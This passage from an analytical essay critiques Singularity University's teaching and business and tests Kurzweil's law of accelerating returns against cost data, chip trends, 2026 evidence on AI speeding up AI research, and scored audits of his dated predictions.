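The third row is the rate for 3D printing that DW took from a study by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that the technology was improving exponentially, though somewhat more slowly than chips. At that rate, a company with a ten-year plan should be thinking about a gain of 18 times, not a billion. A smaller version of the lesson still holds, and it is worth paying to learn. If a technology doubles every two years, a manager who simply repeats the first year's gain will make a serious error, expecting it to be about five times better after ten years when it will be 32 times better.

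Extending one exponential curve to all of technology requires separate evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds the same step in writing about AI from Vinge onwards. These writers argue that because computer hardware has grown exponentially, technology in general must do so too, and will continue indefinitely. The examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has written of "Moore's Law for everything", and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The argument fails if growth follows an S-curve and levels off, or if a technology never becomes a matter of information.

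A cheaper component also doesn't guarantee the result that people want. According to The Daily Beast's *Singularity University*, Diamandis told an executive class that self-driving cars would eliminate all driving deaths within the next decade. Better chips help software to drive, but they don't remove the ordinary cars already on the road, many of which will run for another ten or fifteen years, or make a legislature ban people from driving them. Nail's solar forecast has the same weakness. Somebody still has to install the panels, connect them to the grid and store the power for the night, and these costs may not fall as fast as the price of a panel.

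Diamandis told the same class that AI would soon surpass the best human doctors and that excellent medical care would become essentially free. The first prediction looks much more plausible than it would have a few years ago, because AI systems have since become very good at diagnosis. The second depends on who pays for nurses, hospitals and drug trials, which can't be predicted from trends in computing.

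### Two critics and the timetable of 2026

The futurist Jamais Cascio made a similar complaint in 2010, in comments he wrote for an article in the journal Nature. IEET, an institute for technology ethics, published them more fully. Cascio had not taken the course but relied on people he knew who had, many of whom were enthusiastic. He thought the teaching dwelt on the spectacular and left students with "no meaningful way to filter the flashy from the transformative". There seemed to be nothing on dead ends, bugs and failures, without which it is hard to judge whether a timeline is plausible. He also thought that lecturers treated each subject in isolation, that the economics was mostly about raising money, and that the policy section was about avoiding politics and regulation.

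Cascio's point about failure is the most important of these because it concerns the evidence for the forecasts. Students who see only technologies that took off will naturally expect others to take off too. In *Ten Lessons Learned from Singularity University's Executive Program*, a course moderator on the blog artrprnr passed on a participant's list of lessons, which begins with advice to fail fast and often and to reuse what you learn. This is sensible for someone running experiments, but it doesn't address Cascio's point that students should know how often whole technologies disappoint.

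The current programme partly answers him. In the sample timetable from the latest cohort, teams in a simulation make a decision and then deal with the failure of their main assumption. A session on transport is described as cutting through the hype about self-driving vehicles, and another covers why advanced technologies do not deliver returns by themselves. Judging by their descriptions, none of the 25 sessions looks at technologies that stalled or at Singularity University's own past forecasts. This would be easy to add, since the organisation has been making predictions since 2009 and has plenty to review.

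Cascio's complaint about isolated subjects mostly no longer applies. Participants use the futures wheel to trace how one change affects other parts of life, and several sessions cover technologies in combination. The programme also covers politics, with one session on AI, chips, energy and satellites as contests of national power and another on jobs. The announced programme for October 2026 also listed a session on ethics and human oversight of AI and a negotiation exercise about privacy and the social good. Neither appears in the later sample timetable, though Singularity University warns that sessions vary between cohorts. A session on how to build an industry includes "regulatory navigation", which still presents regulation as an obstacle.

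Progress in AI has made another part of the criticism outdated. A student in 2010 who became convinced that AI would be enormously important was right, and better informed than many computer scientists of the time. But the student also heard about many other technologies, and Cascio asked how to tell which of them to take seriously. The 2026 programmes still present AI alongside blockchain, mixed reality and new kinds of food, and a participant who gave them all equal weight would get a distorted picture of the present.

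In 2015, at a meeting Singularity University had organised in the Netherlands, Nikola Danaylov, a blogger and podcaster on the singularity, attacked its business more than its lectures. Danaylov (2015), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". He said it withheld hundreds of recorded lectures for fear that people would stop paying to attend, while Stanford and MIT were putting courses online free. Speakers who had once charged around $100,000 for an event, he said, now asked for a quarter or half a million. He also argued that Singularity University failed nearly all of the six Ds. For example, it had not digitised its teaching, and it was the reverse of demonetised. He jokingly credited it with being deceptive and with being highly disruptive to its customers' bank accounts.

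Danaylov mentioned that Singularity Hub, the news site that Singularity University had bought, never called him back about a writing job, and he also said he loved the organisation. Soon after he published the talk, Nail phoned him and told him that some of his points were good and others bad, but didn't say which.

Much of the argument still applies in 2026. The company advertises its small classes and urges people to apply early because places may run out. It offers a free monthly online conversation, and Singularity Hub publishes news, but the main course is still taught in person to people who have paid. According to Danaylov, the mission was to improve a billion lives within ten years. The company now counts more than 15,000 graduates of the Executive Program and more than 200,000 leaders "inspired". It could fairly add people helped by companies its students founded, but it would need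 a great many of them to reach a billion.

The company has a decent defence against the charge of hypocrisy, because many participants call their classmates the best part of the week, and a free video cannot replace them. But this defence weakens the case for the six Ds. Anyone can copy the lectures for almost nothing, yet the price of the course has not collapsed. Buyers were paying to spend time with other senior people, and better chips do not make that cheaper. The same may be true in many of the industries whose managers come to learn about their own disruption.

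Danaylov also objected that an organisation named after the singularity avoided the subject. He reported that Salim Ismail, one of its best-known speakers, often said that the organisation was not really about the singularity, and he complained that it looked only 5 to 15 years ahead. Eleven years later, the most important events in AI have fallen inside that window, which unexpectedly strengthens his criticism. The sample timetable has several sessions on using AI at work and one on AI's path from tools to autonomous systems, but no session is described as being about an intelligence explosion, the idea that gave the early Summits their purpose. Danaylov was wrong, however, in suspecting that the owners were preparing to sell the organisation, most likely to Google, which never bought it.

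### From non-profit to company

Singularity University began changing its legal form in 2012. The company that took over the name is a benefit corporation, which may make a profit but also commits to a public purpose.

Danaylov pointed out that Singularity University took a stake of about 5 per cent in the start-ups it helped, so it gained most when a student answered a grand challenge by founding a company with something to sell. He added that the World Wide Web and Wikipedia would have made poor candidates. Cascio had noticed the emphasis on financing as early as 2010, so the change of legal form cannot have caused all of it.

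The other incentive comes from the executives. A full class of 120 at the 2026 price brings in about $1.9 million before discounts, while Google's grant, which helped to pay for the summer programme, was $1.5 million a year. The company therefore has good reason to look after senior managers, and to keep them feeling that change is urgent and that they are not ready for it. A lecturer who told the class that most of these technologies would take thirty years would be harder to sell. On its sales page, the company first claims that the world is accelerating and most strategies are not, then calls the fee "a rounding error" compared with the value of one better decision, which might be true for a large firm.

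In February 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Google had ended its grant to Singularity University and that faculty members were frustrated by the company's focus on profit. The investigation also included allegations of misconduct by individuals, including harassment and discrimination.

Nail (2018) replied within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*. He said that many of the accusations concerned the earlier organisation and people who had left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. He acknowledged that Google had reduced its funding for the summer course, by then called the Global Solutions Program, but said the company had decided months earlier to pause and redesign it. That decision had also left 14 staff without an assignment, he said, and the company let them go. He added that Google was still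 supporting another of the company's start-up projects and might reconsider the summer course when it returned.

Nail's order of events may well be right, and it matters for whether Google had lost faith. It matters less for the teaching, because on either account the company stopped its long course on global problems and continued its short courses for executives. Nail mentioned a new group of investors in the same statement, and the company announced a $32 million funding round that year.

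In 2026 the company's main menu lists the Executive Program, a course on the future of AI, custom training for firms, and Abundance360. It lists no summer course for people who want to work on clean water. Singularity University has also advertised an AI Bootcamp on adopting and governing AI systems. TechSmart (2026) reported that the university's partner organisation in South Africa has relaunched the Executive Programme as a twelve-month course, because many companies are experimenting with AI but few have put it to much use. Most of those customers presumably already know that AI is coming and want to know why it has not yet done more for them, which the example of thirty doublings does not explain.

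## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the measured data

Singularity University expects technology to keep doubling because of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. The arithmetic of thirty doublings gives no reason to expect this by itself. Kurzweil set out the law in his 2001 essay and devoted the second chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats it as proof that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely. A trend in the price of computing would need unusually strong evidence to support that conclusion.

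### From one S-curve to the next

Kurzweil argues that each round of technological progress should be faster than the last because people use their best tools to make the next ones, as when engineers design computers on computers. He accepts that any single method runs out. Shrinking the transistors on a chip, for instance, follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers reach the method's limits. In his account, another method then takes over, so the curve for computing as a whole keeps rising. Success also attracts money, which increases the growth rate itself.

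Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines used to count the 1890 United States census. The machines on the chart used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the fifth to reach its limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it. He counts technology as a continuation of evolution, so he sees the same acceleration in the whole history of life, in which the first cells took billions of years to develop and early humans only a few million.

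The picture of overlapping S-curves is fairly conventional for computing. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on genetics, explains decades of exponential growth in chips and hard drives in much the same way. But S-curves don't determine when the next method will arrive. Suppose each method makes computers a thousand times better before it levels off, and a successor arrives every 20 years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so performance doubles every two years on average. If the next successor takes 40 years to arrive, the average doubling time becomes four years. Kurzweil's evidence that the next method will arrive in time is that this has happened on four occasions.

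Kurzweil argues that technology should keep growing exponentially because the resources behind it, ever better tools and human ingenuity in a changing market, are almost unlimited. Rabbits in a new country, by contrast, multiply only until the food runs out. Matter and energy must eventually limit computation, but Kurzweil puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

### The double exponential

Kurzweil claims more for computing than a constant doubling time. He reports that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. On a logarithmic scale, where a plain exponential is a straight line, his 49 machines lie along a line that bends upward. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula he fitted to the machines is

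C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

where C is calculations per second for a thousand dollars and y is the year. Working out the doubling time from this formula shows how strong the claim is:

| Year | Doubling time under Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 10.5 months |
| 2050 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 4 months |

Kurzweil also derives the shape from a small model. He assumes that the power of computers per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build them, and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives a plain exponential. To get the second level, he lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too:

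dW/dt = k · N(t) · W, with N(t) = aᵗ

The solution has aᵗ in its exponent, so it is a double exponential. The essay's general formula simplifies to one with t² in its exponent, which grows more slowly, but this looks like an algebra error, and the fitted formula does not repeat it.

Kurzweil's more important assumption is that new knowledge arrives in proportion to what people already know. He calls this conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects, but easy ideas may run out first. If new knowledge instead arrived in proportion to the square root of existing knowledge, and the budget stayed fixed, knowledge would grow with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. Better tools would still help to make better tools, so this feedback alone does not guarantee even plain exponential growth.

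### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose a technology starts at 1 unit, doubles every two years at first and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 units. When an exponential with the same start and initial growth rate has reached E units, the S-curve has reached E/(1 + E/1000).

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
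| 13.6 | 111 | 100 | 10% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 97% |

At a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve lies only 10 per cent below the exponential, and its growth rate has slowed by only a tenth. Real data scatter by more than this gap between the curves. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated that the cost of a transistor typically strays from its trend by about a quarter in a single year, and the cost of a solar panel by about 15 per cent. With scatter like the transistor's, a forecaster would need nearly 50 years of data to reduce the uncertainty in the growth rate to the size of the slowdown. In the example, the technology goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half in about six years.

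The data on chips could fit either a slowing exponential or an S-curve some way below its midpoint, because the two look much the same. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first, later every 18 months and then every two years, and that earlier researchers had fitted S-curves to chip performance too.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, based his objection on this ambiguity. In 2002 he compiled thirteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe, from the formation of galaxies to the internet, and fitted both kinds of curve to the spacing between them. He judged the S-curve the better fit. It implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline, and that the universe is about halfway through its life. The second implication should have made him more cautious about drawing conclusions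 from the curve.

Kurzweil's 2005 book uses lists of this kind to support the opposite conclusion. It plots fifteen of them on a single graph with logarithmic scales, showing the age of each event against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present. Critics replied that the choice of events produces the line, because people remember recent history in more detail. If a historian names about as many events from the last ten years as from the ninety before them, and as many again from the nine hundred before those, the gaps shrink in proportion to age and the line appears whether or not anything accelerated. Kurzweil answered that fifteen sources, including encyclopedias and museum lists, could hardly share one author's bias. But they could easily share a bias from being compiled in the same century, and I think it would take a list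 written in 1800 to settle the matter.

In 2021 Modis also tested the exponential trend against recent history. If the trend had continued, he said, the previous twenty years should have produced about five new milestones, each comparable to the transistor or nuclear energy, and he could find none. The AI systems of 2026 belong on any such list, but they count as only one milestone, well short of five.

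### What the price records show

Prices are better evidence than milestones because nobody has to decide what counts as a great event. Béla Nagy, who spoke at the 2009 Summit, later used cost data to test forecasts of technological trends. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For every past year they could, Nagy and his colleagues fitted six competing formulas to the data up to that year and compared the forecasts with what actually happened.

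Two simple formulas did well. In a general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law made slightly better forecasts. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it.

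These results support part of Kurzweil's argument. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many ordinary industries, though at a slower pace than in computing. Bill Gates once called such improvement rare and said that computing had spoiled people. Nagy and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so the upward-bending line Kurzweil draws for twentieth-century computing is not just a product of his choice of machines.

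The errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, which runs from almost free to about twice the cost of the coal power of the time.

Farmer and Lafond explained why this happens. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m years and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

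τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. With five years of data, a ten-year forecast has about five times the typical error of a one-year forecast, and a twenty-year forecast about nine times. These are errors in the logarithm of cost, so in dollars they are multiplicative. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 6,391 forecasts from past data. The errors grew with distance much as predicted, but their squares were about twice as large as in this simple version, because a year of unusually fast cost decline tends to follow another.

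They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The rates differ enormously:

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years |
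| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Cost rose |

Only five of the 53 technologies became cheaper by more than 12 per cent a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes. Most of the rest are industrial chemicals, which became cheaper by 2 to 10 per cent a year. Coal, which is not in the table, costs about the same as it did in 1890, adjusted for inflation.

The records also provide a rough test of whether technologies in general are speeding up. If they were, forecasts that extend the recent rate would be too pessimistic, and more so at longer distances. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Few of their records are long enough to test such distant forecasts, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown, but the records show no sign of the general speed-up that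 a single law for all technology would require.

The evidence that many technologies improve steadily, each at its own rate, is therefore strong. But the data probably overstate progress in technology as a whole, because the researchers used whatever records they could find, and people rarely keep thirty years of prices for a product that failed. It is also hard to tell from the records why costs fall. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes Moore's law and Wright's law nearly impossible to tell apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. The forecasts would diverge if demand stopped growing, because costs would keep falling over time under Moore's law, while progress would slow under Wright's law. Kurzweil needs something closer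 to Moore's law, since he presents the pace as a property of technological evolution, which continues through wars and recessions.

### Chips after 2001

Anyone can now check Kurzweil's formula against data on computing. In a 2022 study for the research group Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and somewhat faster for the processors popular with AI researchers. In 2024 Epoch AI put the improvement for AI chips at about 30 per cent a year, nearly the same rate.

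Over the fifteen years of the 2022 study, a doubling every two and a half years is a gain of about 70 times, while Kurzweil's formula gives about 26,000 times. Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Neural networks can work with less precise arithmetic, and newer chips have special circuits for it, which might multiply the measured gain by ten. Even then, the formula is too high by a factor of more than thirty. Price-performance has kept improving exponentially, as Kurzweil said it would, but the doubling time has lengthened since 2001 instead of shortening as he predicted.

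Dan Luu, a programmer who used to work for a chip maker, complained in a 2022 review of futurists' methods that Kurzweil fits curves without regard to how chips work. In the 2001 essay, for example, Kurzweil reasons that electrons in a smaller circuit have less far to travel, so each halving of transistor size brings extra speed as well as extra transistors. But the extra speed also depended on smaller transistors using proportionately less power. That relationship ended in the mid-2000s, when current began to leak through the tiny parts and faster chips became too hot. Processor speeds, which had risen for decades, almost stopped rising. Engineers had reason to worry about heat well before then, but nobody could have predicted the problem from a chart of 49 machines.

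Kurzweil can fairly reply that his argument never depended on any particular method. Chip makers responded to the heat problem by putting many slower processors side by side, which turned out to suit neural networks extremely well. This was a way forward, but it brought slower improvement than the old method, a possibility that his law leaves out.

In a 2017 essay, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who gave the 2007 Summit's keynote, listed "exponentialism" among seven common mistakes in predicting AI. His example was Apple's iPod, whose storage doubled about once a year and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have produced a pocket device with about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Brooks argued that exponential growth can stop because it reaches a physical limit or because nobody has a reason to pay for more.

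Storage kept getting cheaper while Apple switched to a different kind of memory and customers began to stream their music, so a defender of Kurzweil could object that Brooks tracked a product instead of a price. But the price of a gigabyte on a hard disk fell about tenfold in that decade, not a thousandfold. Prices also depend on demand. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the price of computing may recently have been rising, as one would expect if better algorithms made every chip more valuable. In that case, Kurzweil's favourite measure, the number of calculations a dollar buys, would fall because AI was improving quickly.

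Brooks has been less accurate about AI itself. He called the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, an isolated event that took thirty years, and warned readers not to expect others to follow regularly. Since then, deep learning has gone from labelling photographs to proving major mathematical theorems. His warning against assuming that breakthroughs will arrive on schedule is still reasonable, but he greatly underestimated how much this one would achieve.

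### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had funded a large brain research institute and had seen how slowly its work went. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's law merely states that past rates will continue and is not a law of nature. They thought that human-level AI would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They said that such understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more people learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. They called this the "complexity brake".

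Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He wrote that many scientific laws describe regular behaviour that emerges from irregular parts. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, for example, but the gas as a whole follows the laws of thermodynamics. He also denied that the brain could be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed. He argued that its design must be highly repetitive, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed, and only about half of that concerns the brain.

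The comparison with gases is weaker than it sounds. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from an enormous number of molecules and repeat the experiment, but technology has only one history, with a handful of changes of method. The genome argument does limit how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand.

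Kurzweil's best reply concerned software, which Allen and Greaves thought was improving much more slowly than hardware. He cited a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. One problem cannot represent all software, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a similar pattern in AI today. The amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level falls several-fold every year, and possibly tenfold or more. These estimates depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and changing some of them could change an estimate nearly tenfold. Even the lower estimates are well above the 30 per cent a year gained from cheaper chips.

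Progress in AI has made most of Allen and Greaves's argument about the mind outdated, for the same reason it has made Fox's doubts at the 2009 Summit outdated. But engineers did not copy the brain's design, the approach Kurzweil considered most promising.

Progress does get harder, at least for chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring more of them. Kurzweil's own model can accommodate this. If new knowledge depends on the square root of existing knowledge, as in the earlier example, but the budget grows exponentially, the result is ordinary exponential growth, because the second level of growth goes entirely into making up for harder problems. This is much closer to what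 happened to chips than the double exponential is. But no industry can keep multiplying its researchers by 18 indefinitely unless machines do the research.

### Feedback in AI research

In 2026, machines have begun to do some of this work. This is the most direct test so far of the first step in Kurzweil's argument, that better tools speed up the making of the next ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) records how well the company's models predict text before the later stages of training. He argues that this one ability underlies most of what the models can do. The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

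*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have missed nearly all of the following year's progress.

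That is an acceleration, but it is far from a smooth curve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through later training and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small but doubts that this explains the bend.

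The LessWrong commenter gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account, the steep section reflects a company catching up and should flatten once the backlog is gone. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit an S-curve beginning its fast phase, and less than a year of data is too little to distinguish the two.

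Other measures give a different picture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of what finished models can do. Three sped up at about the time models began to reason at length before answering. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line. The latest jump in loss does not appear in the broad capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

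METR's staff spent months examining Anthropic from inside to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the published part as showing that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, with each faster round producing a still faster one, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

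Kurzweil's model assumed that progress compounds. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that AI progress so far has not. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. Each company's line was nearly straight before and after its bend. AI agents were not yet good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from the same new training method at different times. A compounding process should produce a second bend at the same company, sooner than the first, but extending the existing lines cannot show whether one is coming.

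## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have fared

Since the late 1980s, Kurzweil has predicted dates for hundreds of inventions, mostly by asking what his exponential curves would make possible and when. Other people also use his record as evidence. In early 2026, Diamandis sent a newsletter titled *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. It offered 100 places at a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil at MIT to readers who each ordered 100 copies of Diamandis's new book, which he hoped would make the New York Times bestseller list.

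Diamandis wrote that Kurzweil had been right for thirty years. Kurzweil now expected human-level AI within three years, followed by "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life for every year that passes. Diamandis concluded, "I believe him." Getting 86 per cent of difficult predictions right is a good reason to take the next one seriously, if that figure is sound and the old predictions were about as hard as the new ones.

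### Where the 86 per cent comes from

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent, and the entirely correct predictions alone make up 78 per cent.

The 147 predictions all come from one book and concern one year, although Diamandis describes them as made since the 1990s. He also praises Kurzweil for being right about when things would happen, not just that they would. The figure is an odd basis for that praise, because its "essentially correct" group consists of predictions that had missed their date. Kurzweil counted them because he expected them to come true within the next year or two.

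Kurzweil's count of his own predictions changed during 2010. After the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed to have failed, Kurzweil replied in January that the book made 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102 were correct or essentially correct. The science journalist John Rennie calculates this as 94.4 per cent in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. By October Kurzweil had counted 39 more predictions in the same book, for a total of 147, and his score had fallen by eight percentage points.

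Kurzweil was right to complain that critics pick out the failures, and rating every prediction is the proper response, but his ratings are very generous. He marked as correct the prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, partly on the evidence of a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, even though the analysts he cited expected one leading type to reach 6 per cent of the chip market by 2015.

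Rennie also complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. In 1990 Kurzweil foresaw ordinary people using networked computers for information and shopping, but the French had been doing this for years on Minitel, a national system with almost three million terminals by 1987. Rennie accepted that a prediction can be true without being new. Kurzweil also deserves some credit for the scale of what he foresaw, since the number of people with internet access grew from about 2 million in 1990 to 124 million in 2000.

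### What other people found

Stuart Armstrong, who spoke about AI predictions at the 2012 Summit, organised two larger checks. For the first, *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, but only one rated all of them. They judged 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, judging 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

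Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent was far better than chance for predictions this specific, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, he admitted that his judgement was a subjective impression. Nobody has a good estimate of that rate. The obvious comparison would be with other people's ten-year forecasts from 1999, but few forecasters have written down as many as Kurzweil did.

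In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. He had 34 assessors, 24 of whom rated every statement, and they made 3,078 judgements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he instructed them to ignore how trivial a statement was, so that "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. He also told them to ignore the sudden move to online classes and meetings during the Covid-19 pandemic, which made a few of the predictions look better than they had a year earlier.

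More than half the judgements were a plain "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue had the best average rating. The next best was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made, which was a good prediction to have made in 1999. Every assessor chose "false" for five statements, all about virtual reality.

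The programmer Dan Luu arrived at a much lower figure in 2022. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent, in the version online at the time. The list included target dates from 1985 to 2019, and Luu read every item literally. By Luu's count, 4 of the 59 predictions that could be rated had come true, or 7 per cent. Adding some borderline items raised the count to 7 out of 62. Several of the correct predictions were safe bets, such as that the world economy would not collapse.

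Luu also objected that Armstrong's percentages are shares of all judgements, not of predictions. If you average the ratings for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 come out as "true". The objection is fair, but averaging also leaves only 32 statements (30 per cent) as "false", whereas more than half of the individual judgements were "false", because an average close to either end of the scale requires near-unanimity among the assessors. A bigger problem is that the assessors were volunteers from one online community and nobody checked their facts. Someone who hadn't heard of a new product could easily have marked a true prediction as false.

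### One prediction, several scores

Most of the difference between 86 and 7 per cent comes from the scoring rules. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution screens would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's: close enough, or a few years late, counts | "Essentially correct": 1 out of 1 |
| Luu's: every part has to be true on time | Wrong: 0 out of 1 |
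| Count each size separately | 1 or 2 out of 4: the book, and perhaps the credit card |
| Armstrong's five-point scale | Probably "weakly true" or "weakly false", depending on the assessor |
| Allow any date up to 2026 | Still wrong: smart rings exist, but without such screens |

Kurzweil cited a wrist computer, some small phones and the iPod nano as evidence for this prediction, and described the nano as not much larger than a credit card.

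Splitting a prediction into separate statements can raise its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gives the prediction a score of 50 per cent, though most people would call it a failure. Any forecaster could improve their record this way by following each bold claim with a remark about what will stay the same.

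Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also make Kurzweil's record look worse. Virtual reality did not arrive on time, so his separate statements about phone calls, medical examinations and sex were all wrong, although he had made only one mistake.

These percentages count safe and wild predictions equally, so they don't give the probability that Kurzweil's next prediction will come true. A forecaster who got eighty safe predictions right and twenty wild ones wrong could claim 80 per cent, but a sensible listener would ignore the next wild one. Human-level AI by 2029 and escape velocity soon afterwards are both wild predictions by the standards of 1999, so the useful evidence is how his other wild predictions turned out.

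### Right but early

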